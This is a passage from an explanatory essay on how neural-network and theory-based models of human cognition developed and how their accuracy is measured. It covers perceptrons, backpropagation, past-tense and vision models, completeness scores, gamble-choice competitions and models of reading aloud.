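No choice of weights avoids this. The harder results in the book concerned perceptrons with a layer of fixed detectors, each taking input from part of an image. Minsky and Papert showed, for example, that such a perceptron can't compute whether the number of dark points is odd or even unless at least one detector takes input from all the points.

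An extra layer of units solves exclusive-or. One hidden unit computes OR, another computes AND, and the output unit switches on when the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off. McCulloch and Pitts could have designed this network by hand in 1943. The difficulty was getting a network to learn it, because Rosenblatt's rule compares each unit's output with a correct answer, and the training examples only give correct answers for the output unit. Minsky and Papert suspected, without proof, that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile".

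### Why the work slowed down

Research on neural networks shrank after 1969, and the proof is usually blamed. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) disputes this account and attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI, whose leaders by then had the funding and authority to decide which approaches counted as promising. Researchers closer to the work disagreed considerably about what the proof meant. Olazaran also points out that people rewrote the history again when interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

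Funding already favored symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, said his office gave Rosenblatt much less money than the Pentagon's research agency ARPA gave symbolic AI (quoted by Olazaran, as cited in KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*). Computing power was another constraint. A reader commenting on *The perceptron controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that early computers were affordable because they reused a small piece of hardware for every calculation, whereas a network needs many connections working in parallel. This is plausible for large networks, but a network needs only three units to compute exclusive-or, and nobody had a standard way to train those either. In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), Olazaran calls the training of multilayer networks the field's "reverse salient", a military term for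 the part of a front that lags behind and holds up the rest.

Papert (1988) retold the standard history as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial, and admitted he was not a neutral observer. None of these accounts quantifies how much each cause contributed. The lack of a training method seems to have mattered most, since more money and faster machines would not have helped much without one. But Paul Werbos described essentially the right method in his 1974 doctoral thesis and hardly anyone adopted it, which suggests the lack of people and money also delayed the field by about a decade.

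### Backpropagation

The method is called backpropagation, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. It replaces the on-off threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. The method can then calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to an error by passing the error backwards through the connections.

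Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0.6 and connects, with a weight of 0.5, to an output unit that gives 0.7 when the correct answer is 1.

1. The error is 0.3. We multiply it by the slope of the curve at that point, which is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.21. This gives the output unit an error signal of 0.063.
2. The hidden unit's share is that signal times the connecting weight, 0.063 × 0.5, times the hidden unit's own slope, 0.6 × 0.4. The result is about 0.0076.
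3. Each weight leading into the hidden unit now changes by the rate times 0.0076 times the input it carries.

Backpropagation can thus correct hidden units, which Rosenblatt's rule couldn't. Unlike that rule, it isn't guaranteed to find weights that work whenever they exist. Its corrections are also tiny, so training can take thousands of passes through the examples. Many neuroscientists doubt that real neurons could send errors backwards as backpropagation does, so a network that behaves like a person after training may have learned quite differently from how people do.

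### The past tense, 1986

Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model of the English past tense was the most disputed neural network model of the time. It had a single layer of adjustable weights and used a version of the perceptron rule instead of backpropagation. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) describes how it worked.

The network could only take inputs of a fixed size, so Rumelhart and McClelland broke each verb into overlapping groups of three sounds. If letters stand for sounds, "cat" becomes #ca, cat and at#, where # marks the edge of the word. They then broke these groups into features, such as whether a sound is a vowel. The network learned to turn the features of "walk" into the features of "walked". It couldn't assemble a word from the features, so they listed likely answers by hand (for "break" they might list break, broke, brake and braked)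 and chose the one whose features best matched the output.

Rumelhart and McClelland trained their network to produce the past tense of 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular. It started with a few very common verbs, most of them irregular, and then learned many more that were mainly regular. Like children, and like Taatgen's later ACT-R model, the network first got irregular verbs right, then made errors like "comed", and then got them right again. It had no explicit rules, and Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children might not need any either.

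Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long list of objections:

- The model wasn't very good at the task. They estimated that it chose the correct past tense for only about 67% of verbs.
- Its errors were often not human ones. It produced "ated" for "eat" and "pang" for "ping", whereas children are much more likely to add "-ed" where it doesn't belong.
- The childlike sequence came from the training schedule. Records of how adults talk to children show no sudden flood of regular verbs.
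- Groups of three sounds are a poor way to represent words. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *algal* and *algalgal*, which contain exactly the same groups, so the model couldn't tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no groups in common, even though they contain the same sounds.

Pinker and Prince proposed that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. According to Kirov and Cotterell, many linguists took the critique as a refutation of neural networks in general. Kirov and Cotterell list thirteen further networks for similar tasks between 1991 and 2000. Most of them simplified the problem, for example by using an artificial language in which every word had three syllables.

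### The past tense, thirty years later

Kirov and Cotterell repeated the test with an encoder-decoder network, a design from machine translation that reads a word one sound at a time and writes the answer the same way. It didn't need groups of three sounds or lists of candidate answers. They used 4,039 verbs, held back a tenth for testing, and kept the mix of verbs constant throughout training. The network learned the training verbs almost perfectly (99.8%) and correctly answered 98.9% of the regular verbs in the test set. It correctly answered only 28.6% of the unseen irregular verbs, but a low score is desirable here because a person who had never come across "throw" would probably say "throwed". The network made no errors like "ated".

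To test whether the network behaves like people, Kirov and Cotterell used an experiment in which Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had asked people for the past tense of about sixty invented verbs. For "rife", some people say "rifed" and some say "rofe". Kirov and Cotterell compared the share of people who gave each form with the probability the network gave it, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the forms in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. A rule-based model that Albright and Hayes published in 2003 scored 0.35 and 0.36.

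That apparent success rested on a single trained network. Networks begin with random weights, so in *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained twenty copies of the same design and found that the starting weights mattered a great deal.

| Model | Correlation with people, regular forms | Correlation with people, irregular forms |
|---|---|---|
| One network (2018) | 0.48 | 0.45 |
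| Twenty networks with different starting weights (2019) | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| Fifty networks, each treated as one participant (2019) | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Albright and Hayes's rule-based model (2003) | 0.35 | 0.36 |

All twenty networks were nearly perfect on real verbs, so their accuracy gave almost no indication of how well each one matched people on new verbs. Corkery and colleagues also tried other ways of scoring the match, including people's ratings of how acceptable each form sounds, and the older rule-based model did better on six of the eight measures. Stopping training early made the networks more human on invented verbs. After ten passes through the data the correlations averaged 0.47 and 0.50, but at that point the networks got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right, far fewer than an adult English speaker would.

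More recent work has moved beyond English, with similar results. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) uses transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Spanish verbs like *poner*, which has the irregular forms *pongo* and *ponga*. The models had to produce a third form of an invented verb after seeing two, a task that 107 native speakers had done in an earlier experiment. They learned the pattern in real verbs but didn't extend it to invented ones as people do. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested people and language models on thirty invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models did better in languages with more speakers, presumably because there is more training text in those languages, and the difficulty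 of the grammar mattered less.

Pinker and Prince were right about the 1986 model but wrong to expect every network to fail in the same way. Whether people use a rule for regular verbs is still unsettled, partly because it is hard to tell whether a trained network contains something equivalent to one.

### Predicting a monkey's neurons

Neural networks succeeded more clearly in vision. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained by backpropagation on more than a million labelled photographs, easily won the main object-recognition competition. Within two years Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in similar networks responded to images much like neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects.

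To test a network, researchers show a monkey images and record from its neurons, then run the same images through the network. They find the weighted combination of the network's units that best reproduces each neuron's responses, and use it to predict the neuron's responses to images they had kept back. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recall in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the result was striking because a network trained only to name objects predicted the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. This suggested that engineers might be building models of the brain without intending to.

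In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and his colleagues launched Brain-Score, a public ranking of neural networks. It scores each network on how well it predicts the activity of neurons in visual areas V1, V2, V4 and inferotemporal cortex, and on how closely its choices in recognition tasks match those of people and monkeys.

Linsley and colleagues found that as networks got better at recognising objects, their best predictions of inferotemporal neurons improved until the networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs. At that point the best predictions explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks did worse. The group found a similar reversal with a second set of recordings and several hundred networks, 111 of which recognised objects as well as people do. One network from 2023 that outperformed people at recognising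 objects predicted the neurons about as well as a small network from 2019.

To find out why, the group asked people to mark the parts of a picture that show what the object is, then checked which parts affected each network's answer. The agreement peaked at about half the variation and then fell, as more accurate networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. Training a network to attend to the parts people had marked improved its match to the neurons. Linsley and Serre helped develop this training method, so they have some interest in showing that ordinary training can no longer improve the match.

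Other researchers see a slowdown rather than a decline. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compares 594 vision networks with brain recordings and reports that better networks generally match the brain better, even near the top of the accuracy range, although each gain in accuracy brings a smaller gain in match. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss institute where Schrimpf now works, also found diminishing returns. These results may differ from those of Linsley's group because the studies used different recordings, and because Linsley's group looked at the best match at each level of accuracy. An average over hundreds of networks can keep rising after the best score has peaked. None of the studies suggests that more accurate object recognition will close the remaining gap soon.

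Matching human errors is a harder test than matching average human accuracy. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Robert Geirhos and others on whether people and networks get the same pictures wrong. If a person and a network are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of pictures by chance, so the researchers used a score on which chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. In 2020 networks scored close to 0. By 2021 networks trained on far more images did better. But on pictures reduced to their edges, which people recognise easily, the ten leading networks on Brain-Score scored only 0.17. In the 90% example, that would mean agreeing on 85% of pictures instead of 82%.

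### Two clocks that tell the same time

Bowers and colleagues think the problem goes beyond low scores, because a network could predict neural activity or people's choices for reasons unrelated to how people see. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, but looking inside one would teach you nothing about how the other works.

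They had evidence that this happens. In one experiment, members of the group added a few pixels to photographs, and the position of the pixels indicated the category. Networks learned to use the pixels and ignored the objects. The group then compared a network like this with monkey neurons by checking whether the same pairs of images produced similar responses in both. With the pixels in certain positions, the network matched the neurons as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

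A network can also score high despite a known difference from people. If you give a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, people call it a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant. Researchers discover this by changing shape and texture separately. Brain-Score included data from such experiments but averaged over all the conditions, which hid the difference. The data were also limited. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, the score for inferotemporal cortex came from three monkeys, and one network ranked in the top ten on one set of V1 recordings but below 110th on another.

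*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies in 2023. *Let's move forward* (DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, 2023), the reply from the Brain-Score team, objected that the critics had offered no better model. It argued that a theory of vision has to work on actual images, and it cited Newell's "20 questions" paper against building a separate small theory for each effect. The team also began turning the critics' list of psychological findings into tests. On the first completed test, of how people perceive shape, some networks came within the noise ceiling. For three others, networks had no standard way to predict what the experiments measured, such as reaction times.

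The critics had named alternatives, such as Irving Biederman's theory that people recognise objects from simple three-dimensional parts. It explains several findings about shape, but nobody can run it on a photograph, so Brain-Score can't rank it. Brain-Score's top-ranked networks fail many of the experiments that his theory was designed to explain.

Some of the other replies showed that researchers can do controlled experiments on networks as well. De Vries, Flachot and colleagues (2023) found that a network trained to recognise objects divides up colours much as people do, while one trained to sort scenes does not, so learning about objects may shape human colour categories. Barton Anderson, Katherine Storrs and Roland Fleming (2023) described a network that learned to summarise and predict images of shiny surfaces without being given any correct answers. It misjudged gloss in the same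 way people do, while a network trained on the true gloss values did not. Results like these answer the clock objection better than a higher score would, because they show which part of the training produces the human pattern. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) accepted much of the criticism and said that the problem was getting worse as networks grew, but that better training could solve it.

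Later evidence has mostly supported the complaint about scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) finds that standard scoring can't distinguish between very different networks. Its alternative test checks whether a network reproduces the pattern of similarities between brain regions, which is stable from person to person. Networks that top the usual rankings often fail this test.

### Counting the years

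| Step | Year | Years since 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| McCulloch and Pitts describe an idealised neuron | 1943 | 0 |
| Rosenblatt publishes a learning rule for a single layer | 1958 | 15 |
| Backpropagation becomes widely known | 1986 | 43 |
| Networks predict inferotemporal neurons in monkeys | 2014 | 71 |
| A network masters the English past tense and partly matches people on invented verbs | 2018 | 75 |

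Neural networks took 43 years to go from the first idea to a training method that people used, and about another 30 to match human data quantitatively in these two areas. The second interval varies with the task. Networks that read words aloud reproduced some patterns in people's response times by 1989, three years after backpropagation became popular. Matching human data on vision took 28 years, much of it spent waiting for large collections of photographs and much faster computers, which psychologists had little control over.

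The last two rows record partial matches. For vision, the data come from monkeys, and networks have continued to explain around half the variation in inferotemporal responses while their ability to recognise objects has gone from below human level to above it. For the past tense, a rule-based model from 2003 is still a serious competitor eight years after Kirov and Cotterell's result.

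## How is accuracy measured, and how fast has it risen?

Researchers score models of cognition in several ways, and most of the scores are hard to interpret on their own. A correlation of 0.45 with people's answers may be close to the best possible if people disagree with one another a lot, or poor if they all answer alike. To interpret a score, readers need to know how well a naive guess and the best possible model would do on the same data. Researchers have estimated both limits for only a few tasks. Two of these, choosing between gambles and reading single words aloud, have long histories of competing models, which makes them good tasks for measuring how fast accuracy has risen.

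### From a penalty to a percentage

Modellers usually average the negative log-likelihood, the penalty from the slot machine example, over all n choices in a data set:

average penalty = −(1/n) × (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln Pₙ)

Each P is the probability that the model gave to what the person did. Suppose 70% of people choose the left-hand gamble in a pair. A model that gives that choice a 50% chance gets an average penalty of 0.693, and one that gives it 60% gets 0.632. A model that gives it 90% correctly predicts what most people do but gets 0.765, worse than the 50% model, because it gives only a 10% chance to what the other 30% of people do. Without some way of telling the people apart, the lowest possible average penalty is 0.611, from a model that gives the left-hand gamble a 70% chance.

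For a quantity such as a price or a response time, modellers more often report the variance explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Models of reading tend to produce times in processing steps instead of milliseconds, so researchers measure accuracy with the correlation between the model's times and people's, which doesn't depend on units. They square it to get the share of the variance the model explains, so a correlation of 0.3 means 9%.

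The noise ceiling on the same scale is the R² of a model that knows the true average answer to every question:

noise ceiling = 1 − (variation among answers to the same question) / (total variation)

The highest achievable accuracy depends heavily on what is being predicted. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) points out that 55% accuracy is strikingly good for predicting from past prices whether a stock will rise or fall, but would be dreadful for predicting the movement of the Earth.

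Their remedy was completeness, which places a model between the naive guess and the ceiling:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

If the naive error is 0.25, the model's error is 0.13 and the best achievable error is 0.12, then completeness is (0.25 − 0.13) / (0.25 − 0.12), or about 92%. This model has removed slightly less than half of the naive error, but almost none of the rest can be removed. The formula works with any kind of error. In the gamble example, the model that predicted 60% has a completeness of 0.061 / 0.082, or about 74%. When the naive guess is the average and the errors are squared, completeness is the model's R² divided by the noise ceiling.

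### Estimating the ceiling with a lookup table

The naive error and the model's error are easy to calculate. The best achievable error is harder because nobody has the perfect model. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated it with a lookup table in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022).

In one of their data sets, 179 Swiss students each named the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of each of the same 50 lotteries. The table stores the average answer for each lottery and predicts that the next student will give that answer. The researchers split the data into ten parts, filled in the table from nine of them, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The table contains no theory of how people value lotteries. It makes large errors because students disagree, but with so many answers per lottery, no model given only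 the prizes and the odds could do much better.

They used the same method for two other tasks. In one, people made a single move in an unfamiliar game with three options. In the other, people tried to write down sequences of eight coin flips that looked random, and the model had to predict the last flip from the first seven.

| Task | Theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Best achievable error | Completeness |
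|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a lottery | Cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games where no option is always worse than another | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games where cooperating would pay much more | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games where one option is clearly best against a random opponent | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
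| Eighth flip in an invented sequence | Rabin and Vayanos's theory of streaks | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The theory of games, called the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to a random player, and others think further ahead. For the first two sets of games in the table, it always predicted the choice that the second kind of player would make. In one game from the data, the three options pay an average of 40, 33 and 63 against a random opponent, so the theory predicts the third. This rule captures nearly all of what is predictable when one option stands out, but it misses about a third in the other sets.

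The lottery result shows why the ceiling matters. Prospect theory removed only 34% of the naive error, but even the lookup table removed only 37%. The 2019 version of the paper reported that prospect theory achieved 95% of the lookup table's improvement, but the formula in that version omitted the step that converts subjective value back into money. The later version includes it.

For the coin flips, the theory correctly predicted that people avoid long streaks. But a table that uses only the number of heads in the first seven flips reached 59% completeness, so the theory had missed something fairly simple. The theory's 14% completeness is a rough estimate, because it beat random guessing by 0.0008 and the standard error of its score was 0.0007.

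A lookup table needs many answers to each question. When Fudenberg and colleagues filled in the coin-flip table from a tenth of their data, its error was 0.2592, worse than guessing. The error fell to 0.2448 with 70% of the data and 0.2441 with all of it. A researcher who sets the ceiling with too little data will make theories look more complete than they are. If few questions were answered more than once, researchers have to replace the table with a flexible machine-learning model. This can cause the same problem, because the model may fall short of the best achievable prediction.

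### What a completeness of 92% leaves open

Critics of ACT-R and Centaur complained that a flexible model can fit almost anything, and completeness doesn't measure that flexibility. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2023) proposed a second measure, restrictiveness, which is higher the worse a theory can fit artificially generated data sets. The paper found that some economic models with only a few adjustable numbers are very flexible, so counting those numbers is not a reliable way to judge flexibility. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes an apparent trade-off in which models that score higher on completeness tend to be less restrictive.

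Both measures judge a theory after a modeller has chosen its best settings. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter version, probabilistic completeness, which scores the whole spread of predictions a theory makes across its possible settings, so a theory that works at only a few settings scores lower.

Completeness also depends on what information the model has about each case. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the Swiss students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, the best achievable error on the other lotteries was 55.45, compared with 65.58 for students in general. Prospect theory, fitted to each group separately, was 96% complete. Better measurement can make a theory less complete without making its predictions worse. This would have happened to a version of prospect theory that ignored the groups, because the best achievable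 error fell while that version's error stayed the same.

### Gambles from 1738 to 1992

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people value money by its usefulness to them, which grows more slowly than the amount. He suggested that it grows as the logarithm of the amount. Someone who owns 100 ducats would then be indifferent between accepting and refusing a fair coin toss that either doubles or halves that sum, even though the bet gains 25 ducats on average. The general form of his idea, expected utility, multiplies the usefulness of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

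By the 1950s experimenters had found choices that no version of expected utility theory could explain. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky replaced it with a theory in which people judge gains and losses instead of total wealth, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities. In 1992 they published a cumulative version that better handles gambles with many outcomes.

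The settings that fitted the Swiss students show how it works. A gain of z francs has a value of z^0.8, and a probability p gets the weight:

weight = 0.9√p / (0.9√p + √(1 − p))

The theory gives a 10% chance of winning 100 francs a weight of 23%. Multiplying that weight by 100^0.8 and converting the result back into francs gives a price of about 16 francs, although the lottery pays 10 on average. A 90% chance gets a weight of only 73%, which gives a price of about 67 francs. The theory thus explains why the same person might buy a lottery ticket and also pay to avoid a small risk.

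Between 1738 and 1992, nobody tracked the accuracy of these theories on a common set of problems. Researchers mostly argued for one theory over another by pointing to a single pair of gambles that one could explain and the other could not. According to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), prospect theory and its early rivals aimed to capture four departures from expected utility, and the list of known departures has since grown so long that a single theory can hardly account for them all.

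### The competitions

Ido Erev, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, and his colleagues tried to settle such arguments with open contests. They published the results of one experiment, invited other researchers to submit models, and scored the models on a second experiment with new gambles. The first round, published in 2010, had three contests. A variant of prospect theory with added randomness best predicted choices when people read a description of the gambles. When people had to learn the odds by trying the options, the best models assumed that people rely on a few remembered outcomes. An ACT-R model won the contest on repeated choices.

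For the next competition, held in 2015, the organisers supplied a model of their own called BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) sets out how it computes a choice. BEAST starts with the average payoff of each option, adds the average of up to three imagined outcomes, and then adds random noise. It has four ways of imagining an outcome:

- It draws one according to the stated odds.
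- It draws one as if all outcomes were equally likely.
- It considers only whether the result would be a gain or a loss.
- It looks at the worst that could happen.

Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure payment. The gamble pays more on average, 3,200 pounds, and usually wins when BEAST draws outcomes by the stated odds. BEAST's other three methods all favour the sure payment. The model has no curves for the value of money or the weight of probabilities.

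*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019; extensively revised 2024) reports that variants of BEAST took the top places in the 2015 competition and that machine learning without any psychological theory did poorly. It also describes the third competition, CPC18. Entrants received data on 210 choice problems and had to predict behaviour on 60 new ones, which the organisers drew and ran several months after announcing the contest. Forty-six teams registered, and twenty models arrived in time. Entrants who answered a survey spent an average of 66 hours building their models.

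The winner was a hybrid called BEAST-GB. It fed BEAST's predictions and other features based on the same ideas into a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Its completeness on the 60 new problems was 92.6%, which fell to 82.8% without BEAST's predictions.

BEAST had some advantages in these contests. Its developers helped run them, and the problems came from a space built to include 14 well-known oddities of choice, all of which BEAST can reproduce. Collecting the test data later kept entrants from tuning their models to the answers, but the choice of problems could still have favored one theory. Still, BEAST's lead was large. On the problems prospect theory was designed for, with stated odds and no feedback, a hybrid using BEAST was 90% complete. When Plonsky and colleagues replaced BEAST with the next best theory, a version of cumulative prospect theory,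 completeness fell to 67%.

Differences between the tasks help explain the gap between that last figure and the 92% from the Swiss students. The Swiss students named prices for plainly described lotteries, all with two outcomes. The competition used a wider range of gambles and asked people to choose between them.

### Ten thousand problems

The team that won CPC18 also suspected that earlier data sets were too small to show what machine learning could do. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected a data set known as Choices13k. It covers choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as the largest earlier set.

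They then used neural networks to search for the best version of each kind of theory. For expected utility, they kept Bernoulli's formula and let a network learn the curve that turns money into usefulness. For prospect theory, a network learned the probability weights as well. They loosened the constraints step by step until they reached a network that took in both gambles and produced a prediction, with no theory built in.

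| Model | Origin of the main idea | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 1738 | Choices13k | 81.41% of majority choices |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 1979 | Choices13k | 82.33% of majority choices |
| Mixture of theories | 2021 | Choices13k | 84.15% of majority choices |
| Unconstrained network | 2021 | Choices13k | 84.81% of majority choices |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1992 | Swiss lottery prices | 92% complete |
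| BEAST-GB | 2018 | CPC18 | 92.6% complete |
| BEAST-GB | 2018 | Choices13k | 96.2% complete |

The first four rows come closest to tracking accuracy on one scale. Bernoulli's formula, with a curve he could not have fitted, predicts the majority's choice with accuracy within 3.4 percentage points of the best network's. But this measure does not test whether a model can predict the size of the majority, such as 55% or 95%. Peterson and colleagues also compared the predicted and actual percentages. On that measure, the largest gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which Bernoulli's formula and prospect theory both rule out. None of 21 other published theories beat prospect theory on the new data.

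The mixture of theories came from studying where prospect theory failed. The model has two curves for money and two for probability, and a network sets the weight on each curve based on both gambles. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips this calculation and predicts a fixed, learned rate of mistakes. It predicted choices in new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data.

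Theories written by people were more accurate than theories learned from data when data sets were as small as those earlier researchers had, but the learned theories overtook them as the data grew. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small data sets had limited how complex psychologists' theories could be. They treated their best network as nearly optimal.

Plonsky and colleagues later tested BEAST-GB on the same collection of problems and got a mean squared error of 0.00842, against 0.0113 for one of the best of Peterson's networks. BEAST-GB's predicted percentages were typically off by about 9 points, compared with 11 for the network, and some of that error was chance variation among the people who answered. When trained on only 176 of the problems, BEAST-GB still slightly outperformed the network trained on about 9,000. The network's accuracy was therefore not the ceiling, and a researcher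 who had treated it as one would have overestimated the completeness of every less accurate theory.

Theory, data and flexible fitting all contributed to the gains, and their shares depended on the amount of data. With 210 problems, removing BEAST's predictions from the hybrid more than doubled its error. With thousands, removing them raised the error only from 0.00842 to 0.00856, though the hybrid still had the features built on BEAST's ideas. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, concludes that theory can improve predictions "even when the theory alone falters".

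Accuracy in predicting choices between gambles appears to have stayed flat for a long time, then risen quickly after 2015. Part of this pattern comes from how accuracy was measured. Researchers had no common test during the flat period, and the rise began when they started holding competitions and collecting large data sets. A similar rise may be starting for games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025), a network trained on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games predicted first moves better than the leading theories did. Other researchers are moving to harder versions of the gambling task. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) adapts BEAST to gambles described in words, without exact numbers.

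### Reading a word aloud

People take about half a second to read a single word aloud, and psychologists can time this to the millisecond. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland trained a network to turn letters into sounds using 2,897 one-syllable English words, and it got about 97% of them right. The network didn't produce response times, so they used the size of its error on each word instead. The error was larger for rare words than for common ones, and largest for rare words that break the usual pattern, such as "pint". People are also slowest to read these kinds of words.

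Other researchers soon found that the network read only roughly 50 to 60% of invented words correctly, while people get about 90%. David Plaut and colleagues largely fixed this in 1996 with a better way of representing letters and sounds.

Both models had passed tests based on averages over groups of words. In 1997, Daniel Spieler and David Balota gave them a harder test, which was to predict the reading time for each word. They timed 31 people reading 2,820 words, most of which the models had been trained on. Seidenberg and McClelland's network explained 10.1% of the variance in these times, and Plaut's, which was much better at reading invented words, explained 3.3%. Word frequency alone explained 7.3%, and frequency, length and the number of similarly spelled words together explained 21.7%.

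This comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks, because Spieler and Balota fitted the three word properties to the response times, whereas the networks had learned only spellings and pronunciations. But a model of how people read should explain at least the variation in response times that frequency and length explain, and neither network did.

The main rival was the dual-route model, which Max Coltheart and colleagues published in full in 2001. One route looks up familiar words in a mental dictionary, and the other sounds out letters by rules, which lets the model read invented words. The model reproduced many experimental findings and several patterns of reading difficulty after brain damage. It too explained less than 10% of the variance between individual words.

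In 2007, Conrad Perry, Johannes Ziegler and Marco Zorzi combined the approaches in a model called CDP+. They kept the dictionary route and replaced the hand-written rules with a small network that learns how spellings map onto sounds.

| Model or predictor | Year | Variance explained in reading times for single words |
|---|---|---|
| Seidenberg and McClelland's network | 1989 | 10.1% |
| Plaut and colleagues' network | 1996 | 3.3% |
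| Word frequency alone | 1997 | 7.3% |
| Frequency, length and similar spellings | 1997 | 21.7% |
| Dual-route model | 2001 | Under 10% |
| CDP+ | 2007 | About 17% |
| CDP++, on a different set of words | 2010 | Over 49% |

CDP+ explained roughly two to three times as much variance as most earlier models, but still less than the three word properties did. Its successor, CDP++, could also read two-syllable words, and its developers reported that it explained over 49% of the variance on words from a much larger collection. The two models' figures are not comparable, because longer words take longer to read, so a set that mixes one- and two-syllable words contains more variance that is easy to explain.

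Seidenberg and Plaut had objected in 1998 that nobody knew how much of the variance was there to be explained, since average times from 31 people contain a good deal of noise. In 2009 Arnaud Rey and colleagues gave a way to calculate it:

reproducible share of the variance = nq / (nq + 1)

Here n is the number of people and q is the variance between words divided by the noise in one person's response to one word. If q is 0.1, the ceiling is 75% for an experiment with 30 people and 93% for one with 140. Testing more people raises the ceiling, and if a model's accuracy does not rise too, the model has missed whatever the larger sample revealed.

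In 2013, James Adelman and colleagues made an unusually precise estimate of how well models explain variance in reading aloud. Four people read the same 2,820 words fifty times each, which let the researchers measure the noise within one reader without mixing in differences between readers. They set aside the effect of a word's first sound, which partly reflects how a microphone picks up speech. A statistical model with 31 word properties explained more variance than any cognitive model did, but it still left about two-thirds of the explainable variance unexplained.

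Twenty-four years after the first network, researchers could account for about a third of the predictable variation in how long adults take to read a short word. Accuracy fell between 1989 and 1996, stayed low, and jumped in 2007 with CDP+. The jump came mostly from theory. Like its predecessors, CDP+ learned from spellings and sounds, so its improvement owed little to more data or to fitting the response times directly, although its developers did adjust some of its settings to match experiments.

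Since then the goal has changed from fitting adult reading times to simulating how individual children learn to read. In 2019 Perry, Zorzi and Ziegler did this with a related model for 622 children, 388 of them with dyslexia. This is arguably more useful than a better fit to the adult data, but it adds no new data point to the earlier record of accuracy.

### What a measure of progress would need

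Researchers would have to give successive models the same test to measure a rate of progress from scores like these. CPC18 comes close to allowing this, since its problems and data are public and *How Many Mechanisms?* was still using them in 2026. But researchers who try many models on the same test data will eventually find one that fits by chance, and Plonsky and colleagues warn that this common practice produces optimistic results. It is safer to fix the rules and draw new problems each time, as the organisers of blind trials in protein structure prediction do.

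The test also needs a known ceiling on scores, which researchers would have to estimate again whenever they add participants or measure something new. Reading research had no known ceiling for about twenty years, so nobody could say whether a score of 10% was poor or respectable. The Newell Test had no scale.

The test should also include tasks that the modellers have not seen, such as choices with a different kind of feedback. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a flexible model that predicts better than a simple theory on one task may predict worse on others. In one such test, BEAST-GB was trained on some choice experiments and gave useful predictions for others.

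These conditions have to hold for long enough to show a trend. Researchers used Spieler and Balota's words for about a decade, and Brain-Score has changed some of its tests since 2018. The gambling competitions of 2010, 2015 and 2018 each used a different set of problems, and the organisers didn't rerun every earlier winner on the later ones. The scores of 92.6% and 96.2% in the table above come from the same model on two different data sets, so the difference between them is not a gain over time.

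## Have language models trained on human choices shortened the work?

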